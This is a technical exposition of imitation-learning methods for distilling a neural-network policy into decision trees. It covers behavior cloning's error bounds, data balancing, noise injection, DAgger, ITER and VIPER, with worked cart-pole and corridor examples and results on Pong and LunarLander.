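*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* cites a three-state problem, found by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, in which the loss does grow with the square of *T*. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models that fix software bugs over many turns, where an early mistake changes all of the model's later inputs.

The formula gives the worst case, and real losses can be far smaller. Dhebar and colleagues' trees for the pole-balancing task disagreed with the network on about 8% of the recorded states. At that rate, the formula allows a loss of about 1,600 over a 200-step episode, eight times the highest possible return. The trees actually lost nothing, because the pole stays up after a wrong push if the next one is right.

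For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, whether errors grow matters more than how many there are, because a tree's torque differs slightly from the oracle's at almost every step. A deviation that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that this can happen even when the oracle itself corrects every disturbance. In the worst case, no method that learns only from the oracle's undisturbed runs can prevent the error from growing exponentially with *T*.

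### When the tree could copy the oracle

Foster, Block and Misra, who wrote *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the square of *T* gives too bleak a picture of learning from recordings. They count episodes instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the tree and the oracle disagree at least once in an episode. If both are deterministic, ρ is the same whether the oracle or the tree is in control, because they stay together until their first disagreement. Episodes without a disagreement have the same return for both. If *R* is the highest possible return, then

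$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\,\rho .$$

The older argument gets its extra factor of *T* by bounding ρ with $eT$, as if no episode contained more than one mistake. But 500 mistakes can spoil only one episode if they all occur in it, while they could spoil 500 if each occurred in a different episode.

Now suppose that some tree of the permitted size copies the oracle exactly, and that the learner finds a tree that matches all *n* recorded episodes. The counting argument for random states applies again, with whole episodes in place of states, and gives with 99% probability

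$$\rho\;\le\;\frac{\ln(\text{number of trees})+\ln 100}{n}.$$

*T* does not appear on the right-hand side. For axis-parallel trees of depth 3 on the pole-balancing task, with 100 thresholds per feature and 1,000 recorded episodes, ρ is at most 5.2%, so the tree loses at most 26 of 500 steps on average. The same data also guarantee a per-step error rate of at most 5.2%, but with that rate the older formula allows a loss of thousands of steps.

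Foster and his co-authors prove a more general version, which also covers policies that choose actions at random. It applies to learners that minimise the log loss, a penalty that grows as the learner assigns less probability to the oracle's action. They also prove that, if the learner can represent the oracle, no method improves on this rate for every class of policies, even if it can query the oracle during learning.

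In their experiments, the imitator was a neural network with the same architecture as the oracle, so it could represent the oracle exactly. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's loss, as a share of the oracle's return, did not grow with episode length. The loss did grow with length in a task where the network had to close brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex network.

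A small tree usually cannot represent the oracle, and more episodes do not change that. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* covers this case briefly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ be the lowest error rate per step that any permitted policy can reach on the oracle's states. The guarantee for ordinary error counting then becomes, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R\,T\left(\frac{\ln(\text{number of policies})}{n}+\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right).$$

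The factor *T* reappears, and the paper notes that it cannot be removed in general. With a reward of up to 1 per step, *R* equals *T*, so the term $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}T^2$ remains however much data one collects.

The paper also has a guarantee for imperfect learners without the extra *T*, but it uses a distance between learner and oracle over whole episodes, which is infinite if the learner gives zero probability to something the oracle does. A tree with one fixed action per leaf gives the oracle's action zero probability wherever the two disagree. Even Farooq and Iqbal's large drone trees disagreed with the network about twice in every 100 steps.

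### Removing duplicates and balancing actions

Filtering the recorded data can reduce the repetition. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) do this in *GANterfactual-RL* for agents that play Atari games. They note that successive frames resemble each other, that a good agent follows the same few routes repeatedly, and that it uses some actions much more often than others. They therefore delete duplicate states and then discard state-action pairs with common actions until all actions are about equally frequent. They use the data to generate images showing how a game situation would have to change for the agent to act differently, but a tree trained on the unfiltered data would face the same problems.

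After deduplication, a state that occurred a thousand times counts as much as one that occurred once. This works for game screens and grids, where states repeat exactly. In the pole-balancing task, the four numbers that describe a state almost never take exactly the same values twice, so deduplication removes almost nothing unless the numbers are rounded first.

Balancing also works on continuous states. If there are *K* actions and the oracle chooses action *a* in a share $p_a$ of the recorded states, balancing multiplies the weight of each of those states by $1/(Kp_a)$. With four actions, the states for an action chosen 5% of the time get five times their natural weight, and those for an action chosen 55% of the time get less than half.

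Dhebar and colleagues compared "regular" recordings with balanced ones on LunarLander, which has four actions. Both training sets contained 10,000 pairs.

| Depth | Recordings | Test accuracy | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | regular | 76.4% | 14% |
| 3 | balanced | 66.6% | 42% |
| 6 | regular | 81.7% | 48% |
| 6 | balanced | 71.5% | 93% |

The balanced trees agreed with the network about ten percentage points less often but landed far more often. At depth 6 they did about as well as the network, which landed in 94% of its episodes. The regular trees probably used their splits on common actions and got wrong some rare actions that landing depends on. Each landing rate comes from a single tree, the median of ten, so another tree might have done better or worse. Still, balancing helped at both depths. There was little room for improvement on MountainCar, where the share of episodes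 in which the car reached the flag rose from 99% to 100%.

Balancing uses an action's rarity as a stand-in for its importance, which does not always work. A good oracle pushes the pole left about as often as right, so balancing would barely reduce the surplus of states with an upright pole. Balancing also gives the same extra weight to every state with a rare action, whether or not that action matters there. Neither balancing nor deduplication adds states the oracle never visited, so the balanced data from the car on the road would still contain no states in the ditch.

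### Adding noise to visited states

*ORCAID* adds new states near the recorded ones. It scales the continuous features to between 0 and 1 and groups the visited states with *k*-means, which places *k* centres so that the squared distances from the states to their nearest centres are small. It increases *k* until another cluster brings little improvement. It then picks a centre uniformly at random, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15 to each continuous feature, and queries the oracle for its action in the resulting state.

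Clustering makes the sample more even, since it reduces a crowded region to a few centres. But *k*-means still puts more centres where there are more states. By a standard result, with very many clusters and a smooth density *p* of states in *d* dimensions, the density of centres is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. In two dimensions, a region 100 times as dense as another therefore has ten times its density of centres. If the states spread over 17 dimensions, the ratio is about 62, so clustering evens out the sample very little. ORCAID may use too few clusters for the formula to be accurate, and visited states may fill fewer dimensions than there are features, but the sample is still unlikely to be even.

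The noise adds states missing from the recorded runs. *ORCAID* gives the aim as countering the small errors that carry a tree away from the recorded routes. Since the oracle labels the new states, the tree can learn how the oracle would return from them. With a standard deviation of 0.15, about one sample in three moves a given feature by more than 15% of its range, and one in twenty by more than 30%. The paper reports that this was enough noise for good results without moving the samples too far from the original runs.

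These new states can be impossible, unlike recorded ones. If a cluster contains pendulums leaning 30 degrees to either side, its centre has cos *θ* = 0.87 and sin *θ* = 0, and no angle has both values. Independent noise on the two features then moves the state further off the unit circle.

The noise is also the same size in every direction, regardless of how the environment's state can change. A wrong push on the cart first changes its velocity and the pole's angular velocity, and only later the position and the angle, but ORCAID's samples shift all four features at once by the same share of their ranges. Some samples give the oracle's response to states the tree may well reach, while others waste labels on states it never will. The noise also stays close to the clusters, but a tree that makes several mistakes in a row may go much further. *ORCAID* therefore adds a dataset aggregation loop,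 which also runs the tree.

### Disturbing the oracle while it runs

Disturbing the oracle's *actions* as it runs in the environment produces states that the oracle rarely visits but that are physically possible. The environment executes the disturbed action, but the label is the action the oracle originally chose. The oracle then has to recover from each disturbance, so the logged data include its corrective actions.

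At each step, Huber and colleagues' agent takes a random action instead of its own with probability 0.2. They leave those steps out of the data because the logged action was not the agent's choice. With access to the network, one could keep those states and record the action the network would have chosen. This would yield a quarter more state-action pairs from the same run without changing the distribution of states, since the random draw does not depend on the state.

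Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, adjust the amount of noise to the learner. Their method adds Gaussian noise to continuous actions, and its aim is that the disturbed oracle should deviate about as much as the learner does. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) sets out the reasoning. If $p(\tau\mid\hat\pi)$ is the distribution of the learner's episodes and $p(\tau\mid\pi^*,\sigma)$ that of the oracle's episodes with noise σ, the distribution shift is at most

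$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau\mid\hat\pi)\,\|\,p(\tau\mid\pi^*,\sigma)\big)},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 if they are equal. The best σ makes the learner's actions as likely as possible under the noisy oracle. Measuring this exactly would require running the learner, so DART uses the noisy oracle's episodes in its place. It fits a learner, compares its actions with the oracle's on the recorded states, resets the noise and records again. For Gaussian noise on a single action, the new σ² is the average squared difference between the two.

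In Laskey and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid robot, DART's noise lowered the oracle's return by only 5% during data collection. Dataset aggregation puts half-trained learners in control, and their return was 80% lower than the oracle's, which on a real robot would mean many falls. In a grasping task with a real robot and human demonstrations, DART did 62% better than training on undisturbed demonstrations.

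Zhang and colleagues show that the noise does not have to be adjusted at all, under certain conditions. They disturb some of the oracle's runs with noise of a fixed size that is the same in every action direction. Their main assumption is that the oracle can recover. Take two runs from the same start, with the oracle in control of both, and let $u_k$ and $u_k'$ be the disturbances added to its actions at step *k*. The distance between the states at step *t* must then satisfy

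$$\lVert x_t-x_t'\rVert\;\le\;C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\lVert u_k-u_k'\rVert,$$

where *C* is a constant and ρ, now a rate of decay, is less than 1. With ρ = 0.9, the largest possible effect of a disturbance shrinks to about a third within ten steps.

Under this and further smoothness conditions, they prove that noise prevents errors from growing exponentially, without running the learner during training. The noise and the learner's mistakes both affect the environment through the actions, so the noise moves the state in the directions in which mistakes can grow. The oracle's labels for those states teach the learner to correct its mistakes. The noise need not cover every direction in the state space, which is the aim of uniform sampling. On simulated running and walking robots, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as DART and dataset aggregation, or better.

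The proof assumes learners that choose continuous actions with smooth functions, so it does not cover a tree with a fixed action in each leaf, whose output jumps at every threshold. One can still disturb the actions, but discrete actions such as "left" and "right" cannot be changed slightly, so they have to be swapped at random, as Huber and colleagues do.

Random swaps also differ from a tree's mistakes in that they rarely continue for many steps in a row. If the random action is drawn evenly from five possible actions, so that the agent deviates from its own choice in 16% of steps, the chance of ten deviations in a row is about 1 in 90 million. A tree that has the wrong action in a leaf repeats it at every step until the state leaves that leaf. Ten wrong pushes in a row are therefore ordinary for a tree, and they take the cart to places that random swaps almost never reach. Adding more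 noise reaches more distant states, but it also makes the oracle fail more often and fills the log with states that neither policy would reach by itself.

As Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, disturbing the actions requires an environment to run and an oracle to query. With only old logs, one can still add noise to a recorded state and keep its recorded action, but this teaches the tree to ignore a deviation it may need to correct. Park and Lee's method avoids this problem for policies that plan a sequence of actions. It disturbs the robot's recorded position and trains only the later part of the plan to match the recording, so the earlier part is free to steer the robot back. This raised the average success rate on 51 simulated robot tasks. The method does not directly apply to a tree that picks one action at a time, because there is no later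 part to train.

With an environment and an oracle, one can find the tree's own mistakes directly by letting the tree drive.

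## States visited by the tree and labelled by the network

*Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, lets the tree control the environment, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the oracle would have taken there, and retrains the tree on those labels. Ross and colleagues published the method in 2011 for any kind of learner.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any tree $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round *i*, choose who drives. At each step the oracle picks the action with probability $\beta_i$, and the tree $\hat\pi_i$ picks it otherwise.
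3. Run this mixed driver for one or more episodes and record every state.
4. Ask the oracle for its action in every recorded state, including those where the tree was driving.
5. Add the new pairs to $D$ and keep all the old ones.
6. Fit the next tree, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, to the whole of $D$.
7. After *N* rounds, return the tree that does best in a validation test.

Usually $\beta_1$ is 1, so the first round records the oracle acting alone. In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is 0 from then on, and the tree chooses every action. Alternatively, $\beta_i$ shrinks by a constant factor each round. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that the formula for the mixed policy describes a random switch between two actions, although it looks like an average of them.

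### Two rounds on the cart and pole

Suppose, as an invented example, that the oracle pushes right when $x+2v+20\theta+4\omega$ is positive and left otherwise. A push to the right speeds up the cart and swings the pole to the left, and together these lower the sum by about 0.8.

The oracle controls the cart first and keeps it within about 0.1 of the centre, so the position changes the sum by at most 0.1 and almost never determines the action. A shallow CART tree fitted to a recording of this run will probably test only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Suppose the tree's thresholds are slightly off, so it balances the pole at a lean of 0.01 radians to the right.

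The tree now controls the cart. To stay under the leaning pole, the cart has to accelerate at about 0.1 units per second squared, and after seven seconds, or 350 steps, it passes the limit of 2.4 units with the pole still up. The oracle labels the 350 states. In about 225 of them the cart is more than 0.3 units right of the centre, and the oracle labels all of these "push right". Pushing right tips the pole to the left, so the cart can then roll back to the left underneath it, although the push first carries the cart further from the centre. Because this large group of states shares one label, the second tree that CART builds pushes right whenever *x* is above 0.3.

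The second tree does worse than the first. When the cart reaches 0.3, the tree pushes right repeatedly, and the pole falls to the left within about ten steps. But the recording now contains states in which the cart is right of the centre and the pole is swinging left. The oracle's label is "right" for the first two of these pushes and then switches to "left". With these labels, a third tree can learn to push right until the pole leans slightly left and then keep it at that angle, which brings the cart back.

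Only about seven pairs per episode contain that correction, compared with the 225 labelled "right", so CART may need several such episodes before it adds a split for them. An oblique tree could have learned the oracle's rule without the extra round, because it can represent the rule in one test and the data from the drifting cart already included the large values of *x* needed to find the right weight for the position.

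Ross and colleagues saw similar recoveries with linear learners. In their kart-racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the learner trained on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its runs did not show how to get free.

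### What DAgger guarantees

Let ε be the probability that the tree and the oracle disagree on a state that the *tree* visits, averaged over the *T* steps of an episode. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action in such a state can cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. In terms of Q-values, *u* is the largest possible gap between the oracle's action and any other. Ross and colleagues prove that

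$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

The proof compares *T* + 1 policies. The first uses only the oracle, the second uses the tree for the first step and the oracle for the rest, the third uses the tree for the first two steps, and so on until the last uses only the tree. Consecutive policies differ in a single step. The tree has chosen every action before that step, so the state there comes from the tree's own distribution. Switching from the oracle to the tree at that step changes the expected return only if the two disagree in that state, and then by at most *u*. Adding up the *T* differences gives the bound.

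For an episode of 500 steps and one disagreement per thousand, the loss is at most one step if *u* is 2, as it is for the car in the ditch if the oracle can drive straight back onto the road. But *u* can be as large as *T*, and then the bound is 250 steps, the same as the $eT^2$ bound for training on the oracle's states. Bastani and colleagues give pole balancing as an example of a large *u*, because a wrong action in a critical state forfeits all later rewards. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) uses the term *recoverability* for a limit on the loss from a single wrong action.

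This bound holds for any policy, but it does not say how to find one with a small ε. For that, Ross and colleagues turn to *online learning*, in which a learner commits to a policy each round and only then sees the data that will judge it. Write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the share of states from round *i* on which policy π disagrees with the oracle. If the trees do all the driving, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is a tree's error on its own states. The learner has *no regret* if

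$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N,$$

where $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The term after the minus sign, $\varepsilon_N$ for short, is the error of the best single policy on the states of all rounds together, chosen with hindsight.

The policies' average error on their own states is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$, so at least one policy has an error no larger than this, and its loss of return is at most $uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$. After enough rounds, the term $uT\gamma_N$ shrinks to a constant, and the loss is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus that constant.

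The number of rounds this takes is roughly proportional to $uT$ if each round provides unlimited data. With a few episodes per round, the proof requires a number proportional to $u^2T^2$. For *u* = 2 and 500 steps, that is a million rounds, ignoring constants, while Ross and colleagues ran 20. The theory therefore explains why the method should work eventually, but not why it works in so few rounds.

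DAgger has no regret for some learners because retraining on all past data, which online-learning theorists call *follow the leader*, changes the policy less and less each round. The proof assumes that the loss is *strongly convex* in the policy's parameters, which means it is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and sides that curve upwards everywhere. The hundredth batch is a hundredth of the data, so adding it can move the lowest point only a little. The policy that collects a batch is therefore almost the same as the policy retrained with that batch included.

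### Why the guarantee fails for trees

A tree's error can have more than one minimum as its split moves. In the one-split example from the first section, the oracle goes right below 0.2, left from 0.2 to 0.6, and right again above 0.6. Suppose uniform states make up 75% of the data and states from the 70/20/10 sample make up the other 25%. Splits at 0.2 and 0.6 then both have the lowest error, 0.325, while a split halfway between them has an error of at least 0.35.

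The best threshold is 0.2 if the share of uniform states is slightly smaller and 0.6 if it is slightly larger. CART switches between the same two thresholds. One more batch of data can therefore change the tree from "right below 0.2, left above" to "left below 0.6, right above", which changes the action in about 65% of the states. The new tree may then visit states quite different from those the old tree visited, and the data does not yet include its errors there.

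Larger trees have the same problem at every split, and a change near the top alters all the splits below it. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree, but adds that with large samples the different trees predict about equally well. Similar accuracy is less reassuring for a policy, because two trees with the same error on the pooled data can lead the agent to different states. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where hospitals retrain a tree as patient records accumulate and may get a noticeably different one. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) measures this instability as the average change in a model's predictions after an update. In DAgger, the corresponding measure would be the share of states in which two successive trees choose different actions.

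Li and Zhang construct environments and sets of policies for which *no* method of picking one policy from the set each round, including follow the leader, has vanishing regret. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only permitted trees are "always left" and "always right", which have no tests. Each episode starts at a fork, where going left or right leads to the room on that side. The agent then stays in that room for nine more steps whatever it does. The oracle goes left at the fork, then chooses right in the left-hand room. In the right-hand room it would choose left.

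The oracle's recording contains one "left" and nine "right" labels, so the first tree is "always right". This tree enters the right-hand room, and the oracle labels all ten states it visits "left". The data now contain 11 "left" and 9 "right" labels, so the next tree is "always left". It enters the left-hand room and adds nine more "right" labels, so the tree after it is "always right" again. The two trees alternate forever, and each is wrong in at least nine of the ten states it visits. A single test for being in the left-hand room would solve the problem.

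Li and Zhang's remedy is to allow random mixtures, which draw one of the permitted policies at each step with certain probabilities. The loss is linear in these probabilities, so no-regret methods work again. But a random mixture of trees is much harder to read or verify than one tree. Their efficient algorithms also assume a routine that finds the best permitted policy for any dataset, and greedy CART is not one.

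Bastani and colleagues write that online learning algorithms with the guarantees DAgger needs do not exist for decision trees, because the loss is not convex. Li and Zhang's later result suggests a narrower claim, that the obstacle is requiring a single tree. Either way, the bound $uT\varepsilon$ applies to a finished tree, and one can measure ε directly by running the tree and querying the oracle in the states it visits.

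### Retraining on all data and keeping the best tree

Researchers use DAgger with CART anyway. Bastani and colleagues do so as a heuristic, training a tree on all the data each round and returning the best one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, fit ten trees in succession, add 10,000 steps of data each round, and keep the tree that scores highest when they run it. Choosing the best policy matters more for trees than for learners with a convex loss. Santana's version of DAgger returns the last policy, but the last tree may have just switched to a bad split.

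The highest of ten measured returns is likely to be partly luck, so a fair estimate of the chosen tree's return needs fresh episodes.

Pooling also limits the density ratio between a past tree's states and the training distribution, and this does not depend on convexity. If *N* rounds contribute equally, each past tree's states make up at least 1/*N* of the data, so the ratio is at most *N*, regardless of the number of features. With ten rounds it is at most 10, compared with 15,242 for even sampling in the eight-feature example. If the newest tree visits the same states as an earlier one, its error on those states is therefore at most ten times its error on the pooled distribution, but this argument fails if every new tree visits new states.

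### ITER

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* introduced a variant called ITER (iterative training). It starts with 20,000 labelled pairs from the oracle's episodes. In each round, it fits ten trees to all the data and runs each for 100 episodes, storing the states the tree visits and the tree's average return. It then takes the tree with the highest return from any round so far, picks 1,000 of that tree's stored states at random, and adds them to the data with the oracle's labels. At the end, it outputs the best tree from all rounds.

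DAgger lets the newest policy generate the states, while ITER uses the best one found so far. ITER's choice keeps a bad tree from filling the dataset with its failures, but the mistakes of rejected trees are never labelled. In the cart example, the first tree lasted 350 steps and the second about 135. ITER would have gone back to the first tree's states and never recorded the pole tipping to the right, unless another tree from the same round had done better. The ten attempts are meant for oblique trees, which vary a lot with their random starting planes, whereas CART produces nearly the same tree each time.

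ITER also labels only a sample of the states. If the best tree balances the pole for 100 full episodes, it visits 50,000 states, of which ITER uses 2%. Sampling loses little information because successive states are similar, but it may miss a mistake that shows up in only a few steps. The researchers chose these numbers to give every method they compared 30,000 pairs, and did not tune them. The oracle's states still make up two thirds of the final dataset. Each round's states make up only a thirtieth, so the density ratio can be as high as 30.

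Since ITER selects trees by return, it can prefer a tree that agrees with the oracle less often but performs better, whereas DAgger's theory uses only agreement. Selecting by return is also slow. The initial round and the ten that follow each run ten trees for 100 episodes per tree, which makes 11,000 episodes for every tree depth, or up to 5.5 million steps for the pole task. But ITER was the only one of the paper's three sampling methods to solve every task it was tested on.

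The researchers also tried collecting states without using half-finished trees. They recorded the states that the oracle visited while it was still learning, when it was presumably making many mistakes, and labelled them with the actions of the fully trained oracle. They used these pairs in a similar iterative procedure, but it did not succeed.

They give no figures or explanation for this failure. Perhaps a half-trained network makes different mistakes from a small tree. It may move erratically through states the tree never reaches, yet never let the cart drift slowly sideways with the pole upright. The data would then contain plenty of corrections, but not for the tree's mistakes. The result fits the idea behind DAgger, that a tree needs labels in the states *it* visits, though one brief report of a failure is weak evidence.

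### Letting a half-trained tree drive

DAgger needs an environment in which bad policies can act safely, because each failure on a real machine may cause damage. In a simulator, early failures only take up computing time, and Kohler and colleagues' whole procedure takes a few minutes, most of it spent running episodes.

Early policies may also visit states that no longer matter once the policy has improved, as Ross and colleagues point out. In the Mario game, the first learners probably produced many examples in which Mario was stuck in the same place. DAgger never deletes old examples, so these stay in the training data. A large network may have enough capacity to fit them, but a shallow tree may have to use one of its few splits on them.

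Letting the oracle take some of the steps reduces both problems. In the Mario game, halving the oracle's share of steps each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the learner took every step from the second round on. The gain is small, since the maximum distance is about 4,300. Lowering the share by only a tenth each round slowed learning.

Too much help from the oracle prevents the mistakes that the data should contain. If the oracle takes half the steps at random, the chance that the tree controls ten particular steps in a row is about one in a thousand, and a slow drift like the cart's may never develop. The same limit appears in Ross and colleagues' analysis, where the bound on the difference between the states visited under mixed control and those the tree visits alone is uninformative until $\beta_i$ falls below 1/*T*. For 500 steps, that happens in the tenth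 round if the oracle's share halves each round, and in the sixtieth if it falls by a tenth each round.

Li and colleagues tested another way to share control in their work on language models that fix software bugs. The learner acts alone for the first part of an episode, the teacher finishes it, and the learner's part grows over time. With a tree as the learner, this would let the tree drift before the oracle steps in, and the recorded data would include the recovery. But in their experiments, choosing at random between learner and teacher at each turn worked better.

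### Labels far from the oracle's own states

DAgger assumes that the oracle chooses good actions in every state the tree reaches. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested trained networks in unfamiliar states. They trained 160 networks to control four simulated robots and started each network from the middle of other networks' successful runs. The networks that had produced these states could almost always continue successfully from them, so success was still possible.

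The results depended heavily on the robot. On a humanoid, networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell in 3.9% of cases when started from their own states and in 81.6% when started from those of other PPO networks. Each humanoid network balanced in its own posture and often fell while switching to it from another network's. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, failure rates from other networks' states were between 2% and 10%.

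A tree that imitates the oracle will probably stay closer to the oracle's states than a separately trained network would. An early, shallow tree may still end up in an unusual posture from which the oracle would also fall. The oracle's labels there do not show the tree how to recover, so adding more of them does not help. In the guarantee, *u* is then large, because the oracle cannot recover from even one wrong action.

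Before relying on the labels, one can easily check whether the oracle recovers when started from states the tree has visited. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar test that needs no tree, in which a network runs normally, takes *k* random actions and then has to continue from there.

A low Q-value from the oracle may also be a sign that its label for a state is unreliable. For one group of humanoid networks, Lan and colleagues found that the average Q-value in unfamiliar states was 103 when the network went on to fall and 305 when it did not. The average in the networks' own states was 590. The ranges for success and failure overlap, so a low value is a reason to test a state, but not to discard its label.

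## Weighting states by the cost of a wrong action

In a pole-balancing task, DAgger counts a wrong push on an upright pole as heavily as one that ends the episode. A small tree will choose the wrong action in some states, so it helps if those are states where a mistake does little harm. VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives a larger share of the training data to states where a mistake does more harm.

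VIPER runs DAgger's loop, with the newest tree doing all the driving after the first round, and adds one step. Before fitting a tree, it draws a new training set from the pool of labelled pairs. The chance of drawing a pair with state *s* is proportional to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

This is the oracle's estimate of the return lost by taking the worst possible action in *s* once. CART then fits a tree to the drawn pairs.

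The weight is therefore low for an upright pole and high for one that is falling but can still be saved. Once the pole is certain to fall, the weight is close to zero because no action makes a difference. Because early trees fail, DAgger's data contains many of these states, but VIPER rarely samples them.

### Why uneven drawing changes the loss

Suppose the pool contains *n* pairs with weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, which add up to *W*. Each draw picks pair *i* with probability $w_i/W$, so the probability that a tree $\hat\pi$ gets a drawn pair wrong is

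$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{W}\,\mathbf 1[\hat\pi(s_i)\neq\pi^*(s_i)]\;=\;\frac1W\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathbf 1[\hat\pi(s_i)\neq\pi^*(s_i)].$$

The sum on the right is the total weight of the tree's mistakes, and *W* is the same for every tree. So the tree that makes the fewest mistakes on the drawn pairs, on average over draws, is the one whose mistakes in the original pool have the lowest total weight. CART's impurity changes in the same way, because with many draws an action's share of a group becomes its share of the group's weight.

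In an invented example, a pool has 95 states with weight 1 and five critical states with weight 50. The five critical states account for 250 of the total weight of 345, so they receive about 72% of the draws. A tree that gets only those five wrong has an ordinary error of 5% and a weighted error of 72%. A tree that gets those five right and 26 of the others wrong has an ordinary error of 26% but a weighted error of under 8%. The first tree would score better under DAgger's criterion, and the second under VIPER's.

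If VIPER makes only 100 draws from this pool, each low-weight state has a 75% chance of never being drawn. Passing the weights directly to CART would have the same effect as sampling by weight, without this randomness.

### Agreeing more and earning less

Bastani and colleagues construct a decision problem in which the worse of two policies has the lower error rate. A small version has a corridor of 19 cells, numbered from −9 to 9, and the agent starts in cell 0 with 30 time steps. A trapdoor in cell −8 leads down to a prize of 30. Cell 9 holds a prize of 29.5, and cell −9 is a dead end. The episode ends when the agent collects a prize, leaves the dead end or tries an impossible move, such as going down where there is no trapdoor. The oracle walks left to cell −8 and goes down.

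The only permitted policies are "always left" and "always right". "Always left" agrees with the oracle in nine of the ten cells it visits, all except cell −8, where it walks past the trapdoor. It earns nothing. "Always right" agrees with the oracle only in the last of the ten cells it visits, and earns 29.5.

This happens because some mistakes lower the return more than others. Walking past the trapdoor lowers it by 30. A step to the right in cells 0 to 7 doesn't lower it at all, because the oracle could still turn round and reach the trapdoor in time. The only step to the right that lowers the return is the one from cell 8 to cell 9, which lowers it by 0.5.

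These costs account for the whole difference in return. In the step-by-step proof of DAgger's guarantee, *u*, the largest cost of any single wrong action, stands in for each of them. Keeping the actual costs instead gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[V_t(s_t)-Q_t(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))\big]\;\le\;T\,\mathbb E\big[w(s)\,\mathbf 1[\hat\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)]\big]\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon,$$

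where the states come from the tree's own runs. The first inequality holds because the tree's action cannot be worse than the worst one, and the second because no weight exceeds *u*.

The middle expression can be far smaller than the last. Suppose an episode has 500 steps and the tree is wrong in 5% of them, but only in states where a mistake loses at most one step. If a mistake in some other state could lose all 500 steps, $uT\varepsilon$ is 12,500, which guarantees nothing, while the weighted bound is 25. If the tree instead makes its mistakes in the critical states, the weighted bound is as large as $uT\varepsilon$.

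Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, measured a similar gap on a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, where every value can be computed exactly. A bound based on the error rate and the largest possible cost was too loose to guarantee anything, while a bound based on the actual costs of the disagreements was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700 and was informative in all fifteen runs. The student was an ordered list of if-then rules, but the proof applies to any deterministic policy, including a tree.

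### What the theory covers

Bastani and colleagues prove their guarantee for Q-DAgger, a version of DAgger that minimises the weighted loss. Let $\varepsilon^w_N$ be the lowest weighted loss that any one permitted policy can reach on the states of all *N* rounds together. After enough rounds, one of the policies found along the way loses at most

$$T\,\varepsilon^w_N+\text{a constant},$$

up to logarithmic factors, compared with $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant for DAgger. The factor *u* has not vanished entirely, because the weights inside $\varepsilon^w_N$ can be as large as *u*.

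The required number of rounds still grows with $u^2T^2$. For a pole task with 500 steps in which a mistake can lose all the reward, that is about 60 billion rounds, ignoring constants. By comparison, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each on the video game Pong.

The chain of inequalities above holds for any finished tree, however it was found. The theorem about finding a good policy requires a convex loss, as DAgger's guarantee does, so it does not cover VIPER's trees.

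VIPER also leaves the time step out of its weights. This is harmless if the oracle's values do not depend on the time left, but in a 500-step task a fall at step 10 loses 490 steps, compared with at most ten for a fall at step 490.

### Tree sizes on Pong and the pole task

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and the return is the score difference over 21 points, from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues' oracle was a deep Q-network, which is trained to estimate Q-values, and it had a perfect return of 21. The trees took as input a few numbers describing the ball and the paddle rather than the screen. The researchers fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 using both VIPER and DAgger, and noted the smallest tree that reached each return.

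| Return | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

These counts include the leaves, so the tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests. Software can check it much faster than DAgger's tree. Because the two methods differ only in the weighting, the comparison is fairly direct evidence that weighting helps. But it covers only one game and one oracle, and because the smallest successful tree was picked, luck may explain part of the result.

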